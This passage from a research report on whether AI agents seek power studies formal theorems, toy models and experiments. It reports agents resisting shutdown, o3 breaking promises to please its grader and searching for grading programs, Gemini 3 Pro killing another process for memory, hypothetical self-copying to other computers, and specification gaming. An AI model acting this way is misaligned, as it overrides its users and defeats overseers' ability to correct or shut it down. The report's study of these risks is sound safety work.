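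The example works because we know a lot about how people acquire values like his. When we know less about how a system acquired its goals, it is harder to rule out the alternatives. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't measure that difficulty, because they apply in the same way whether the designer is careful or careless.

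Thorstad also argues that catastrophe doesn't follow from a tendency to keep options open. An agent may not pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals, and it may pursue some things only within limits. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, we would need to show that they want power enough to do so and that they lack competing values strong enough to stop them, and the theorems don't show either.

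### How much can an onlooker predict?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if an agent's basic desires are selected at random. He finds that rational agents would still be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their current desires. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving options.

A simple calculation shows how a bias towards leaving less to chance can arise. An agent chooses between two menus. One contains two certain outcomes, and the other contains two coin flips, each between a further pair of outcomes. If the agent's values for all six outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, it prefers the menu of certain outcomes about 59% of the time and the menu of coin flips about 41% of the time. The value of a coin flip is the average of its two outcomes, so it is rarely very high,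 and the better coin flip tends to have a lower value than the better certain outcome.

None of this amounts to a drive to take over. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

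One recent response, *The Veto Variable* (2026), tries to avoid random goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal is. It derives this from premises about persistence instead of a distribution over goals, and argues that Gallow's objection to such distributions therefore doesn't apply. But it concedes to Gallow that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The argument also depends on its premises about persistence being true of the systems we are interested in.

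Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergent power-seeking. He replaces the MDP with a finite series of choices and chance events that leads to a final outcome. The agent knows its own goals, but an onlooker knows only that the agent cares about something, that no outcome is favoured in advance, and that no utility function is ruled out.

Under these assumptions, if one choice makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, plus some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the choice expands what the agent can bring about in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk to get it. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a surviving agent could normally produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information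 also counts, because an agent can always ignore it.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because they usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to make. His proof compares two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

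An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dislikes one will rule out the bad one, because that guarantees a good outcome, while the alternative gives a probability of only 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome will instead raise that outcome's probability to 1/2, because ruling out another would raise it only to 1/3. If we don't know whether an agent is easy or hard to please, we can't say which of these kinds of power it will want. The impatient agent in the waiting game had four good rewards and one bad one, so its concerns were those of an agent that is easy to please.

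These problems matter less if an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent might still decline if it had to give up too much to get that power, or if its prospects were already very good. But in a world where many agents limit each other's power, no agent can expect anything close to absolute power, and trying to get it is risky. Tarsney concludes that in such a world, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI systems will do.

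He also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever toppings any of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without having taken it from the others. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other, one person can be sure of getting the pizza they want only if the others can't prevent it.

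## Does an agent give up power once it knows its reward?

The theorems on most reward functions compare two actions at a single decision point, so they don't show whether an agent that knows its reward keeps its options afterwards. In the waiting game, a far-sighted agent always gives them up. Its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2 on the way to whichever final state it prefers.

Turner expects an agent to give up power once it knows its reward. He notes that most policies don't seek POWER all the time, and he compares agents to consumers, who earn money so that they can spend it. An agent may choose the action with more POWER at one step and give up that POWER at the next.

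### Accumulating and spending

Harris develops this observation into a two-phase account in *Summary of the sequence*. A reader had objected that a machine built only to make paperclips might be useless for anything else and still be powerful in the ordinary sense. Harris replied that such a machine would begin by accumulating POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into an enormous computer. That computer would be just as useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins, which is why having it counts as high POWER. The machine would then use up its POWER making paperclips, and each step would leave it less able to switch to thumbtacks if its goal changed. He concludes that "zero POWER should be the end state of a pure X-maximizer".

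Harris calls the story hypothetical and assumes that the machine actually pursues paperclips and that its goal is stable. Under those assumptions, the machine gives up only the ability to achieve goals it doesn't have, so it loses nothing it cares about.

The machine's loss of POWER doesn't help anyone else, though. The shop gets the student's savings when she buys her oven in the first example, but the people who used to live on Earth get nothing back when the machine turns its computer into paperclips.

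### Five cells in a row

A small corridor of five cells in a row shows both phases. One cell, equally likely to be any of the five, gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there, and the other four give nothing. At every step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, and γ = 0.9.

An agent that starts d steps from the reward can attain 0.9^d of the highest possible value. At an end cell, the distances to the five cells are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the average is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656)/5, or 0.82. POWER is slightly higher because it leaves out the current state's reward.

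| | End cells | Cells next to the ends | Middle cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attainable value (share of the maximum) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| POWER | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Suppose the agent is at one end and learns that the reward is at the other. As it walks there, its POWER rises from 0.89 to 0.96 and then falls back to 0.89, as the two-phase account predicts. But the agent passes through the middle only because the middle is on its way to the reward.

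This happens in larger environments too. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that bottlenecks, such as a hallway between rooms, have high empowerment, and links empowerment to closeness centrality, a measure of how few steps separate a place from the others. Agents with very different goals pass through such places, whether or not they seek power.

The agent loses power in the second half of its walk only if we average over the goals it might have had as well as the one it actually has. If we count only its actual goal, its POWER rises from 0.73 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end.

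### The experiment that Harris proposed

Harris suggested testing his account by running an agent several times, plotting its POWER at every state it visits, and checking whether POWER rises and then falls in most runs. The corridor has only 25 combinations of starting cell and rewarded cell, few enough to check by hand. The agent's POWER rises and then falls in eight of them, only rises in six, and only falls in another six. In the remaining five, the agent starts on the rewarded cell.

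So most runs in the corridor do not have the shape Harris expected. Making the corridor longer brings the share that do closer to half, but never up to it. In a world with one central cell and eight dead ends around it, however, 56 of the 81 combinations (69%) start in one dead end and finish in another, so POWER rises and then falls. We would therefore learn at least as much about the map as about the agent from this experiment.

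Comparing agents that learn their goals at different times would be more informative. If the starting cell and the rewarded cell are both random, an agent that knows its goal from the beginning finishes with the same POWER on average as it started with. An agent that must wait to learn its goal spends that time in the middle, where POWER is 0.96. Once it learns the goal, it moves to the rewarded cell, where POWER averages 0.92. In the corridor, then, POWER drops on average because the agent had moved to the middle before it knew its goal.

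Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, later released POWERplay, a free toolkit for calculating POWER in small environments. The company hoped a graduate student could use it to get new results within a week. Nobody appears to have published results from the experiment, although an obscure or unpublished run may exist.

The closest published work estimates empowerment instead. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how strongly agents' actions influenced what happened later as they worked on websites. In one test GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had to do administrative tasks for an online shop, but first had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (Real empowerment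 can't be negative, but their estimate of it can.)

GPT-4o was given its task at the start, so this is an informed agent gaining power because the task requires it. Song and colleagues did not test whether its empowerment fell again as it finished. Their estimates can also be misleading. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, had high estimated empowerment on a set of Reddit tasks that it did badly, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site and wandered around the real internet. Estimated empowerment could therefore rise in an experiment like the one Harris proposed because the agent is lost.

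### What a goal costs in empowerment

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measured how much empowerment an agent has left once it commits to a goal. Ordinary empowerment covers every sequence of actions the agent could take. They added the requirement that the agent's choices earn at least a certain reward on average. The parameter μ sets how strict this is. At μ = 0 the requirement has no effect, and when μ is very large the agent has to act almost optimally.

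The researchers tested this in a 9-by-9 grid with walls. The agent lost one point for each step until it reached its goal, and one move in five slipped sideways. Looking two steps ahead, an agent with no commitment had an average of 1.93 bits of empowerment across all cells, roughly a free choice between four outcomes. The average fell towards zero as the researchers made the condition stricter. At μ = 128, most cells had about 0 bits, and only four cells, from which several routes were good enough, still had about 0.4.

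This decline is less dramatic than it seems, because the agent in the grid can still go everywhere it could before. The new measure leaves out moves that would sacrifice too much reward, much as a commuter who is late for a train rules out all but the one or two streets that will get her to the station in time. Some loss of empowerment therefore follows almost directly from the definition, and the numbers give its size in this particular grid.

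In a 12-by-12 grid, the shortest way to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where an agent has few options. With μ = 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. With μ = 0.04, it went in and stopped one cell further on. It reached the goal from every cell only with a stronger commitment, μ = 0.17. So an agent that gives weight to both its options and its reward may never give up its options, and so never finish the task.

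An agent can also keep its options open for a while without losing reward. Another grid had two goals, one behind cells with a penalty and the other behind cells where the agent often slipped. The researchers ran the agent with two settings of μ. In both, it followed a central route from which it could still reach either goal, and left that route only when it had to. In one of the two settings, it did exactly what an optimal policy would do.

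Catenacci Volpi and Polani then tested whether the options were useful. One agent took the shortest route through a tunnel, and another took a longer route through open space. After five to eight steps, the researchers moved the goal to a random cell. Across 10,000 simulations, the agent in the open did no worse after the move and may have done slightly better. The researchers counted steps only after the goal moved, so this comparison leaves out the extra steps of the longer route.

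These results may not apply to POWER. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a measure of how well an agent can attain a range of goals, which is closer to POWER than empowerment is. The two measures were correlated in randomly generated environments, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### Can the agent get its options back?

The advantage in the changed-goal test was probably small because the agent could turn around. The agent in the corridor can too. If it has walked to an end cell and is then given a new random goal, it can attain 0.82 of the maximum on average, compared with 0.88 from the middle. Its POWER is lower at the end because a new goal is, on average, a few steps farther away, but it can still reach every cell and can regain the lost POWER by walking back to the middle.

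The agent's POWER can get close to Harris's zero only if the agent does something it can't undo. Suppose it must lock itself into one of five cells to collect any reward there. Its POWER once locked in is 0.2, because there is a one-in-five chance that a random goal puts the reward in that cell. With 100 cells it would be 0.01. If each cell instead had an independent reward between 0 and 1, as in the waiting game, its POWER once locked in would still be 1/2. So POWER gets close to zero only when the agent's steps are irreversible and the final state satisfies almost none of a wide range of possible goals. Turning a planet into paperclips would meet both requirements, but repairing a program usually would not.

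The accumulation phase has a limitation too. The reader who asked about paperclips also asked whether people only lose power as they age, since every decision rules something out, which would make babies more powerful than adults. Harris agreed with this reasoning and suggested an experiment in which the agent dies after a fixed number of turns.

The reader's point holds for a perfectly patient agent even without death. Before a move, the agent can already reach everything it can reach afterwards, and the delay doesn't reduce the value of what it reaches. In the limit as γ approaches 1, no action can therefore raise its POWER on average. In the corridor, the POWER of all five cells approaches 1.

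POWER can rise only if delay matters. The student's savings give her more POWER because she can open the bakery now instead of in five years. If she were immortal and perfectly patient, she would lose nothing by starting with no savings. For the same reason, far-sighted agents can acquire huge resources without any rise in POWER as γ approaches 1. Tracking the resources themselves is therefore an easier way to see how long an informed agent keeps accumulating.

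### An agent that keeps accumulating

A model made up for this report shows how an agent can know its reward function and still keep gathering resources. The agent starts with one unit of stock, which could be money, machines or computing power. The stock doubles every period until the agent converts all of it into output, which it can do only once. The agent's reward depends on the output, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

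Suppose the agent gets a fixed reward for producing at least 1,000 units and nothing for producing fewer. After nine periods it has only 512 units. After ten it has 1,024, so it converts the stock and stops, because waiting longer would only delay the reward.

Now suppose the reward is proportional to output. Converting the stock after n periods is worth 2^n units discounted by 0.9^n, or 1.8^n. Each further period of waiting raises this value by 80%, so the agent waits until the last period it has. If that is period 30, it will have 2^30 units by then, a little over a billion.

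Both agents know their reward functions from the beginning. They behave identically for the first ten periods, so someone who saw only those periods couldn't tell which agent was about to stop.

If there is no last period, the agent with proportional reward has no best plan, because whenever it plans to convert its stock, it would do better to wait one more period. If it keeps following this reasoning, it accumulates forever and never produces anything.

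The agent with proportional reward waits only if its patience (γ) times the growth factor is more than 1. If γ were 0.9 and the stock grew by 5% per period instead of doubling, that product would be 0.945, and the agent would convert its single unit immediately. At γ = 0.9 the stock has to grow by more than 11% per period to make waiting worthwhile, but at γ = 0.99 just over 1% is enough. Since nothing real can double indefinitely, even a patient agent would stop waiting once growth fell below its threshold.

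An agent can also accumulate resources while using them. Suppose it uses part of its stock each period and the rest doubles. Its reward each period is the logarithm of the amount it uses, so each additional unit adds less reward than the one before. With no final period, the best plan at γ = 0.9 is to use 10% of the stock each period, starting with the first. The remaining 90% doubles, so the stock still grows by 80% per period.

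Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, in which economists have studied for decades why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources. In the growth model, this is true for some reward functions and false for others, even when the agents are equally patient and the stock grows equally fast.

### Protecting what it has

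Knowing its reward function doesn't by itself make an agent spend its power. In the growth model, that depends on whether the goal has a ceiling, how fast resources grow, how patient the agent is and how much time it has. If the agent does spend power, it can regain it only if its actions are reversible. It may also have a reason to keep some power even after it has achieved its goal.

Suppose the agent that made its 1,000 units receives a reward of 1 per period for as long as they exist. At γ = 0.9, the units are worth 10 if nothing threatens them, but only 6.9 if there is a 5% chance each period that something destroys them. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3.1 for complete protection. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, the same threat reduces the units' value from 100 to about 17, so it would give up as much as 83.

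Capping the goal thus removes the agent's reason to produce more, but not its reason to protect the output it already has. Protecting it might take spare computing power, or control over anyone who might interfere, including people who want to dismantle the output or switch the agent off. In a safe environment, the agent would have no reason to do this. Elsewhere, how much it would do depends on how serious the threat is and whether more resources would reduce it.

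Doubt about whether the task is complete has a similar effect. If 5% of the units are faulty, a stock of 1,024 will yield only about 973 good ones. The agent has to let the stock double once more, to 2,048, before it can be confident of having 1,000 good units. The chance of failure is then so small that another doubling would not be worth the delay.

An agent can run down its reserves late in a task without having learned anything new about its reward function, because reserves against disaster become less useful as the end approaches. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that have to survive on a limited budget. With a large enough budget, an agent can ignore the danger of running out and take the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs for this shrinks as it gets closer to its time horizon.

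An agent that expects another task has less reason to use up its power. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that agents keep their empowerment so that they can lose it later, when someone gives them a task they don't yet know. Such an agent knows its current reward function but not its next one, so it may use the power its current task needs and keep the rest.

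## When does a trained AI system learn its task?

In the waiting game, we can choose the exact step at which an agent learns its reward function. Nobody can do this for a system like a chatbot. Its developers adjust a neural network many times, and there may be no single step at which it acquires a goal. To apply the argument about uninformed agents to such a system, we need to know what goals, if any, it has after training.

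### What reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm changes the network so that the behavior that preceded a high score becomes more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of software tests. The algorithm needs the score to adjust the network, but the network doesn't have to represent the score.

In 2022 Turner used this to argue that trained agents do not generally aim for reward. He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to the bin, and those are probably about rubbish. When the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

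One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. If the robot earns reward only when rubbish lands in the bin, training also selects for getting rubbish into the bin just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably find the optimal policy. But the proofs require the agent to try everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

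This was a difficulty for the power-seeking theorems, which treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In May 2023 Turner added a note to his earlier post extending the theorems to more realistic goals. He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct. But he judged it practically irrelevant to alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, because reward functions are not goals and real systems don't follow optimal policies.

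Turner has since changed part of his argument. He had assumed that a system has learned nothing about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will end up optimising reward, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce one that does so spontaneously.

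Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a coding task.

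The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. As training went on, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on coding style, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

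These results show that reward can shape a model's aims fairly directly, but not that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values the grader's approval in itself or only as a way to avoid modification. The promise test also gave the models no chance to tamper with their own reward, which is what Turner's prediction is about.

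A model like the late version of o3 has to work out what its particular grader rewards each time it starts work, rather than having learned one fixed task in training. Højmark and colleagues note that if there is no grader, the approval it was tracking is undefined. An unsupervised system with no assigned task would be in this position, and its training would give little indication of what it would do next.

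### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that an agent may not learn the reward function its trainers used. They assume that it learns some reward function under which everything it did in the training states was optimal. They call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did in training, so both are in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

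Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down gives it a reward once. If it carries on, it can reach places that it never saw in training and can return to repeatedly. Suppose shutting down is optimal under some training-compatible reward function. The reward for shutdown must then be higher than the reward for any of these places, since a far-sighted agent could collect theirs again and again. If we swap the shutdown reward with the reward of one such place, the agent will carry on instead. The new reward function fits the training data as well as the old one, because the swap involves only states that training never reached.

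With n such places, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% with nine places. A place counts only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one, so a less patient agent has fewer places that count. For example, if the agent could stay in a place ten steps away, its visits would add up to about 3.9 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.67 at γ = 0.8.

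The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. If every step has a negative reward, shutting down may be the agent's best option. A mixture of positive and negative rewards matters less. Suppose the agent can settle immediately in any of nine places, and their rewards and the reward for shutdown are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.9, shutdown is then optimal for only about 0.2% of reward functions, because one good place is enough to make the agent carry on.

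This agent already has a definite reward function when it faces the choice, though its trainers don't know which one. The result is therefore about an agent that knows its task, as are the theorems it builds on.

It also depends on the assumption that training picks a goal from the set at random. Turner objected to this assumption in the comments on an online version of the paper. He had studied a network that moved a mouse through mazes, where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five corner during training. In new mazes, the network tended to steer the mouse toward the top right, and toward cheese more strongly once it was there, much as Turner had predicted from what training had reinforced. A randomly chosen reward function could have sent the mouse anywhere, because most reward functions that fit this training have nothing to do with cheese or corners in new mazes.

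Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong, and said the paper was not about language models. But she claimed that we can predict power-seeking even when we can't predict much else, and she had not meant the set to predict where the mouse would go. She thought a system drawn to cheese and corners would probably show some power-seeking too. Another commenter added that a policy can be optimal for a reward function without explicitly representing it. Turner still expected goal-directed systems to converge on similar means, but he didn't think the paper had given a valid argument for that.

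The two goals people consider for CoinRun are getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. Either one gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown only until the agent achieves it. But a reward function chosen at random nearly always makes some unvisited place worth staying in forever, which gives the agent a permanent reason to avoid shutdown.

### A planner that receives a goal late

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in an online discussion with Turner which comes first in training, the ability to plan or the goals.

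Ngo considered a highly intelligent agent that can already make long-term plans but has no goals. If it were then trained on a random reward function, he expected that it would probably develop strong instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. If training instead started with a randomly initialised network, he thought the network would probably get stuck early on in behaviour that works reasonably well, and never form the concept of a goal. Developers also choose the rewards throughout the growth of a system's abilities, so they might produce a system that is very capable in some respects but lacks what it needs for large-scale ambition.

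Turner agreed that the path of training matters, but defended studying optimal policies first because they were a simpler problem. He also thought that anyone whose design was safe in realistic training but unsafe at the optimum should be able to explain why. Ngo replied that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still held the narrower view that the theorems are informative about systems that plan with an internal utility function.

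Ngo's planner comes closest to having distinct periods before and after it learns its task. But unlike the driver, who expects a request and prepares for it, a planner with no goals has no reason to prepare for a future task because it doesn't care how well it will do. On Ngo's account, the planner's instrumental goals appear after training gives it something to want. It would therefore seek power after it has a goal, which is the reverse of the pattern for an uninformed agent.

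Language models fall somewhere between Ngo's two cases. Developers first train them to predict text, which teaches them a good deal about how people make plans. They are therefore far from randomly initialised networks when reinforcement learning begins. But the text is also full of people and fictional machines pursuing goals, so we can't assume that the models have no goals at that point.

### Training before there is a task

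Some training methods have a phase with no task. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that first explores an MDP over many episodes without a reward function. It then receives any number of reward functions and has to compute a nearly optimal policy for each from the data it has already collected. Their algorithm ensures that the agent visits every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching, because any of them might matter for a later reward function.

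In the waiting game, such an agent would take the candy in some episodes and wait in others, and would visit both chocolate and hug. It would finish every episode in a final state, where POWER is only 1/2, but it would lose nothing by doing so because the next episode begins at start again. It freely gives up options in each episode to build up knowledge of the environment. A driver on a single shift can't restart the evening, so she can't explore like this without giving something up. Whether a pre-task phase makes an agent keep its options open therefore depends on whether its mistakes are permanent.

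Other methods train an agent to do many different things. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach et al., 2018) gave an agent a random skill number at the start of each episode, while a separate network was trained to predict the number from the states the agent visited. The agent earned reward when its behaviour made the number easy to predict. With no other reward, simulated robots learned to walk and jump. In the waiting game, an agent with three skill numbers could use one for each final state. The final state would then reveal about 1.58 bits about the skill, which equals the empowerment of start over two steps. But each skill takes the agent to a state with no empowerment, because the agent is rewarded for using its options and has no reason to preserve them.

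An agent can also receive reward for being in states with high empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) showed that such an agent swings a pendulum upright and balances it there, without any reward for balancing. The researchers chose empowerment as the objective, so although this behavior resembles gathering options before a task, it doesn't show whether an agent would seek empowerment merely because it was waiting for a task.

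More recent work aims to build systems that can take on a new task immediately. In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta presented a model that controls a simulated human body. They trained it without a task reward, using recordings of human movement to keep its behaviour lifelike. It could then pursue a new reward function, reach a pose or copy a movement without further training. In 2025 and 2026, empowerment researchers also turned to measuring empowerment, and Song and colleagues estimated it for language-model agents. None of this work examines whether an agent that expects a task holds on to resources while it waits.

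### A task in the prompt

A language-model agent receives its task in the prompt, but the prompt may not specify what counts as success. For example, someone who asks an agent to repair a program rarely says whether hidden tests will run afterwards or whether anyone will read the code.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported how o3's written reasoning changed during the reinforcement learning that built up its capabilities. This training included no alignment tasks, yet the share of alignment test runs in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about grading and oversight, including on hard engineering problems. In one scenario, it considered a wider range of hypotheses about what the environment rewarded as training went on. In another, its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

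So more training made the model consider more possible criteria for success. The effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with Codex, its coding tool. However, a model can also act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this kind of uncertainty might affect what an agent does. Suppose a coding agent believes there is a 70% chance that only the visible tests count and a 30% chance that hidden ones count too. A quick repair passes only the visible tests, so it succeeds 70% of the time. A thorough repair passes both, but has a 10% chance of failing for some other reason, so it succeeds 90% of the time. The agent should choose the thorough repair. If it could first find out which tests count, it would succeed 97% of the time, by making the quick repair when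 only the visible tests count and the thorough repair when the hidden ones count too.

Finding out is therefore worth up to seven percentage points to the agent. It might ask the user or search the computer for the grading program. OpenAI found that o3 did more of this searching as training went on. The agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to seek information, and possibly access that its developers didn't intend it to have, but not spare money or computing power, which wouldn't help it choose between repairs.

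The timing also differs from that of an agent that expects to learn its reward function. The score usually arrives after the agent's last action, if at all, which is too late for the agent to use any options it kept open. An agent that expects further instructions in the same conversation is more like the driver, and has a reason to keep old files and avoid changes it can't undo.

### When power becomes a goal

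Turner has suggested another way training could blur the division between gathering power and using it. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and with little supervision, and many of those tasks require some power, such as access to accounts, money or computers. Each time a system acquires what it needs and succeeds, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so. Those computations might come to steer the system towards having power whether or not the current task needs it.

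He compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. People give higher ratings to answers they like, so training may have strengthened a habit of pleasing people along with a habit of answering well. Broader training could strengthen such habits. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to make AI systems pay more attention to graders, because this earns reward in many environments. A habit of acquiring resources might spread for the same reason.

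In the mild form Turner imagines, the system reserves a little more computing power than it needs, which is wasteful but not dangerous. In the serious form, it copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original, and explains that this will help it serve its user. Neither form requires a long-term plan, and the system might sincerely believe that it is acting for the user. Turner presents this as a hypothesis, and predicts that systems that act autonomously will be easy to steer towards power and will sometimes seek it in situations unlike their training.

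If he is right, finishing a task would not make the system give up its power. The growth model from the previous section shows how slightly a system could value power and still hold on to it. With a fixed reward for making 1,000 units, the agent converted its stock after ten periods. Suppose it also values each unit of stock it holds at a hundred-millionth of the fixed reward per period. If it has 30 periods, it does better to wait until the last one to convert. Holding the stock for the extra 20 periods is worth about 1.6 times the fixed reward, and it still gets the fixed reward at the end, though at a discount.

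The result is this extreme because the stock keeps doubling and the agent values every unit equally. A system with a slight habit of over-ordering might behave differently. But the two agents look the same for the first ten periods, and a trainer who rewards successful conversions would reinforce both. Turner makes the same point about real training, where a system that wants power only for the task takes the same actions as one that wants power for itself. He hopes trainers could tell them apart by basing feedback on the network's internal activity. Their behaviour could differ once the task is complete and the system no longer needs what it has acquired, but training that stops then can't reward a system for giving it back.

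## What do AI systems do when they have no task, or time to spare?

If training stops when a task is complete, developers learn little about what a system does with the time left over. One way to find out is to leave a system running with no task. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* with six language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. Every cycle's prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent could keep notes from one cycle to the next and send messages to a human operator, who usually only replied. It couldn't run code or affect anything outside the experiment.

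The agents kept busy in all 18 runs. In seven runs the agent gave itself a project, in four it experimented on itself, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs of o3 and GPT-5 produced projects, and all three runs of Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

One o3 agent, starting from the idea of ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave some trails that attract other ants and some that repel them. It wrote a program to test the algorithm and found four bugs by stepping through the code without running it. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead.

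None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session. They had chances to ask, since together they sent the operator about 80 messages, though o3 sent only two in its three runs. The agents could otherwise accumulate little except notes. By the end of a run, Opus 4.1 had an average of about 32 entries in its memory, and Grok 4 had about six.

We could count the notes as a mild form of gathering options, since knowledge is useful for many goals. But an agent that simply followed the prompt would also have filled the database, because the prompt described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it had a database of memories.

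These agents also had no reason to expect a task later. They were like the agent in the waiting game that never learns its reward function, which has no preference for options. The argument about uninformed agents therefore doesn't imply that they would seek power, and Szeider's results don't test that argument. An agent that expects an assignment in an hour might behave differently.

The o3 agent's run suggests that a system may not go long without a goal. The agent began with the broad aim of building up knowledge, and by the third of its ten cycles it was working on its algorithm. If other systems do the same, a system with a free night would spend most of it pursuing a goal it had chosen. Whether it sought more resources would then depend on the project. Designing an algorithm on paper takes almost no computing power, while training a large neural network takes a lot.

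Eighteen runs are also too few to rule out rare behaviour. If an agent asked for more capabilities in 5% of runs, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing no such request in 18 independent runs.

### Agents with a task

Most of the measurements concern agents that have a task, and some definitions of power-seeking require one. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes power-seeking as a sub-goal that a system adopts to better achieve its assigned objective. Taken literally, this means an agent without an objective can't seek power. The paper does include one test in which the system is asked about power without being given a task, and another that checks for power-seeking as a step towards a task. But these are separate tests, so a difference between their scores could have causes other than whether the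 system has a task.

One of their scenarios shows how a task can lead an agent to take resources. Gemini 3 Pro had to train a classifier on a computer with only about 200 megabytes of free memory, and it shut down another agent's process to make room. The prompt had encouraged this, though, by describing a competition for limited resources in which shutting others down was one of the usual methods.

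In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) tested models in a more ordinary role, as administrators of a Linux computer. They looked for agents that acquired resources, avoided oversight or resisted being shut down beyond what the task required. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, they estimated that models did so between 0 and about 5% of the time. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected it every time. The low rates are therefore unlikely to result from a test that can't detect power-seeking, although subtle power-seeking is presumably harder to spot than the kind a prompt asks for. Other problems were more common, including resistance to having a goal changed and specification gaming, which means meeting a task's stated criteria without achieving their purpose.

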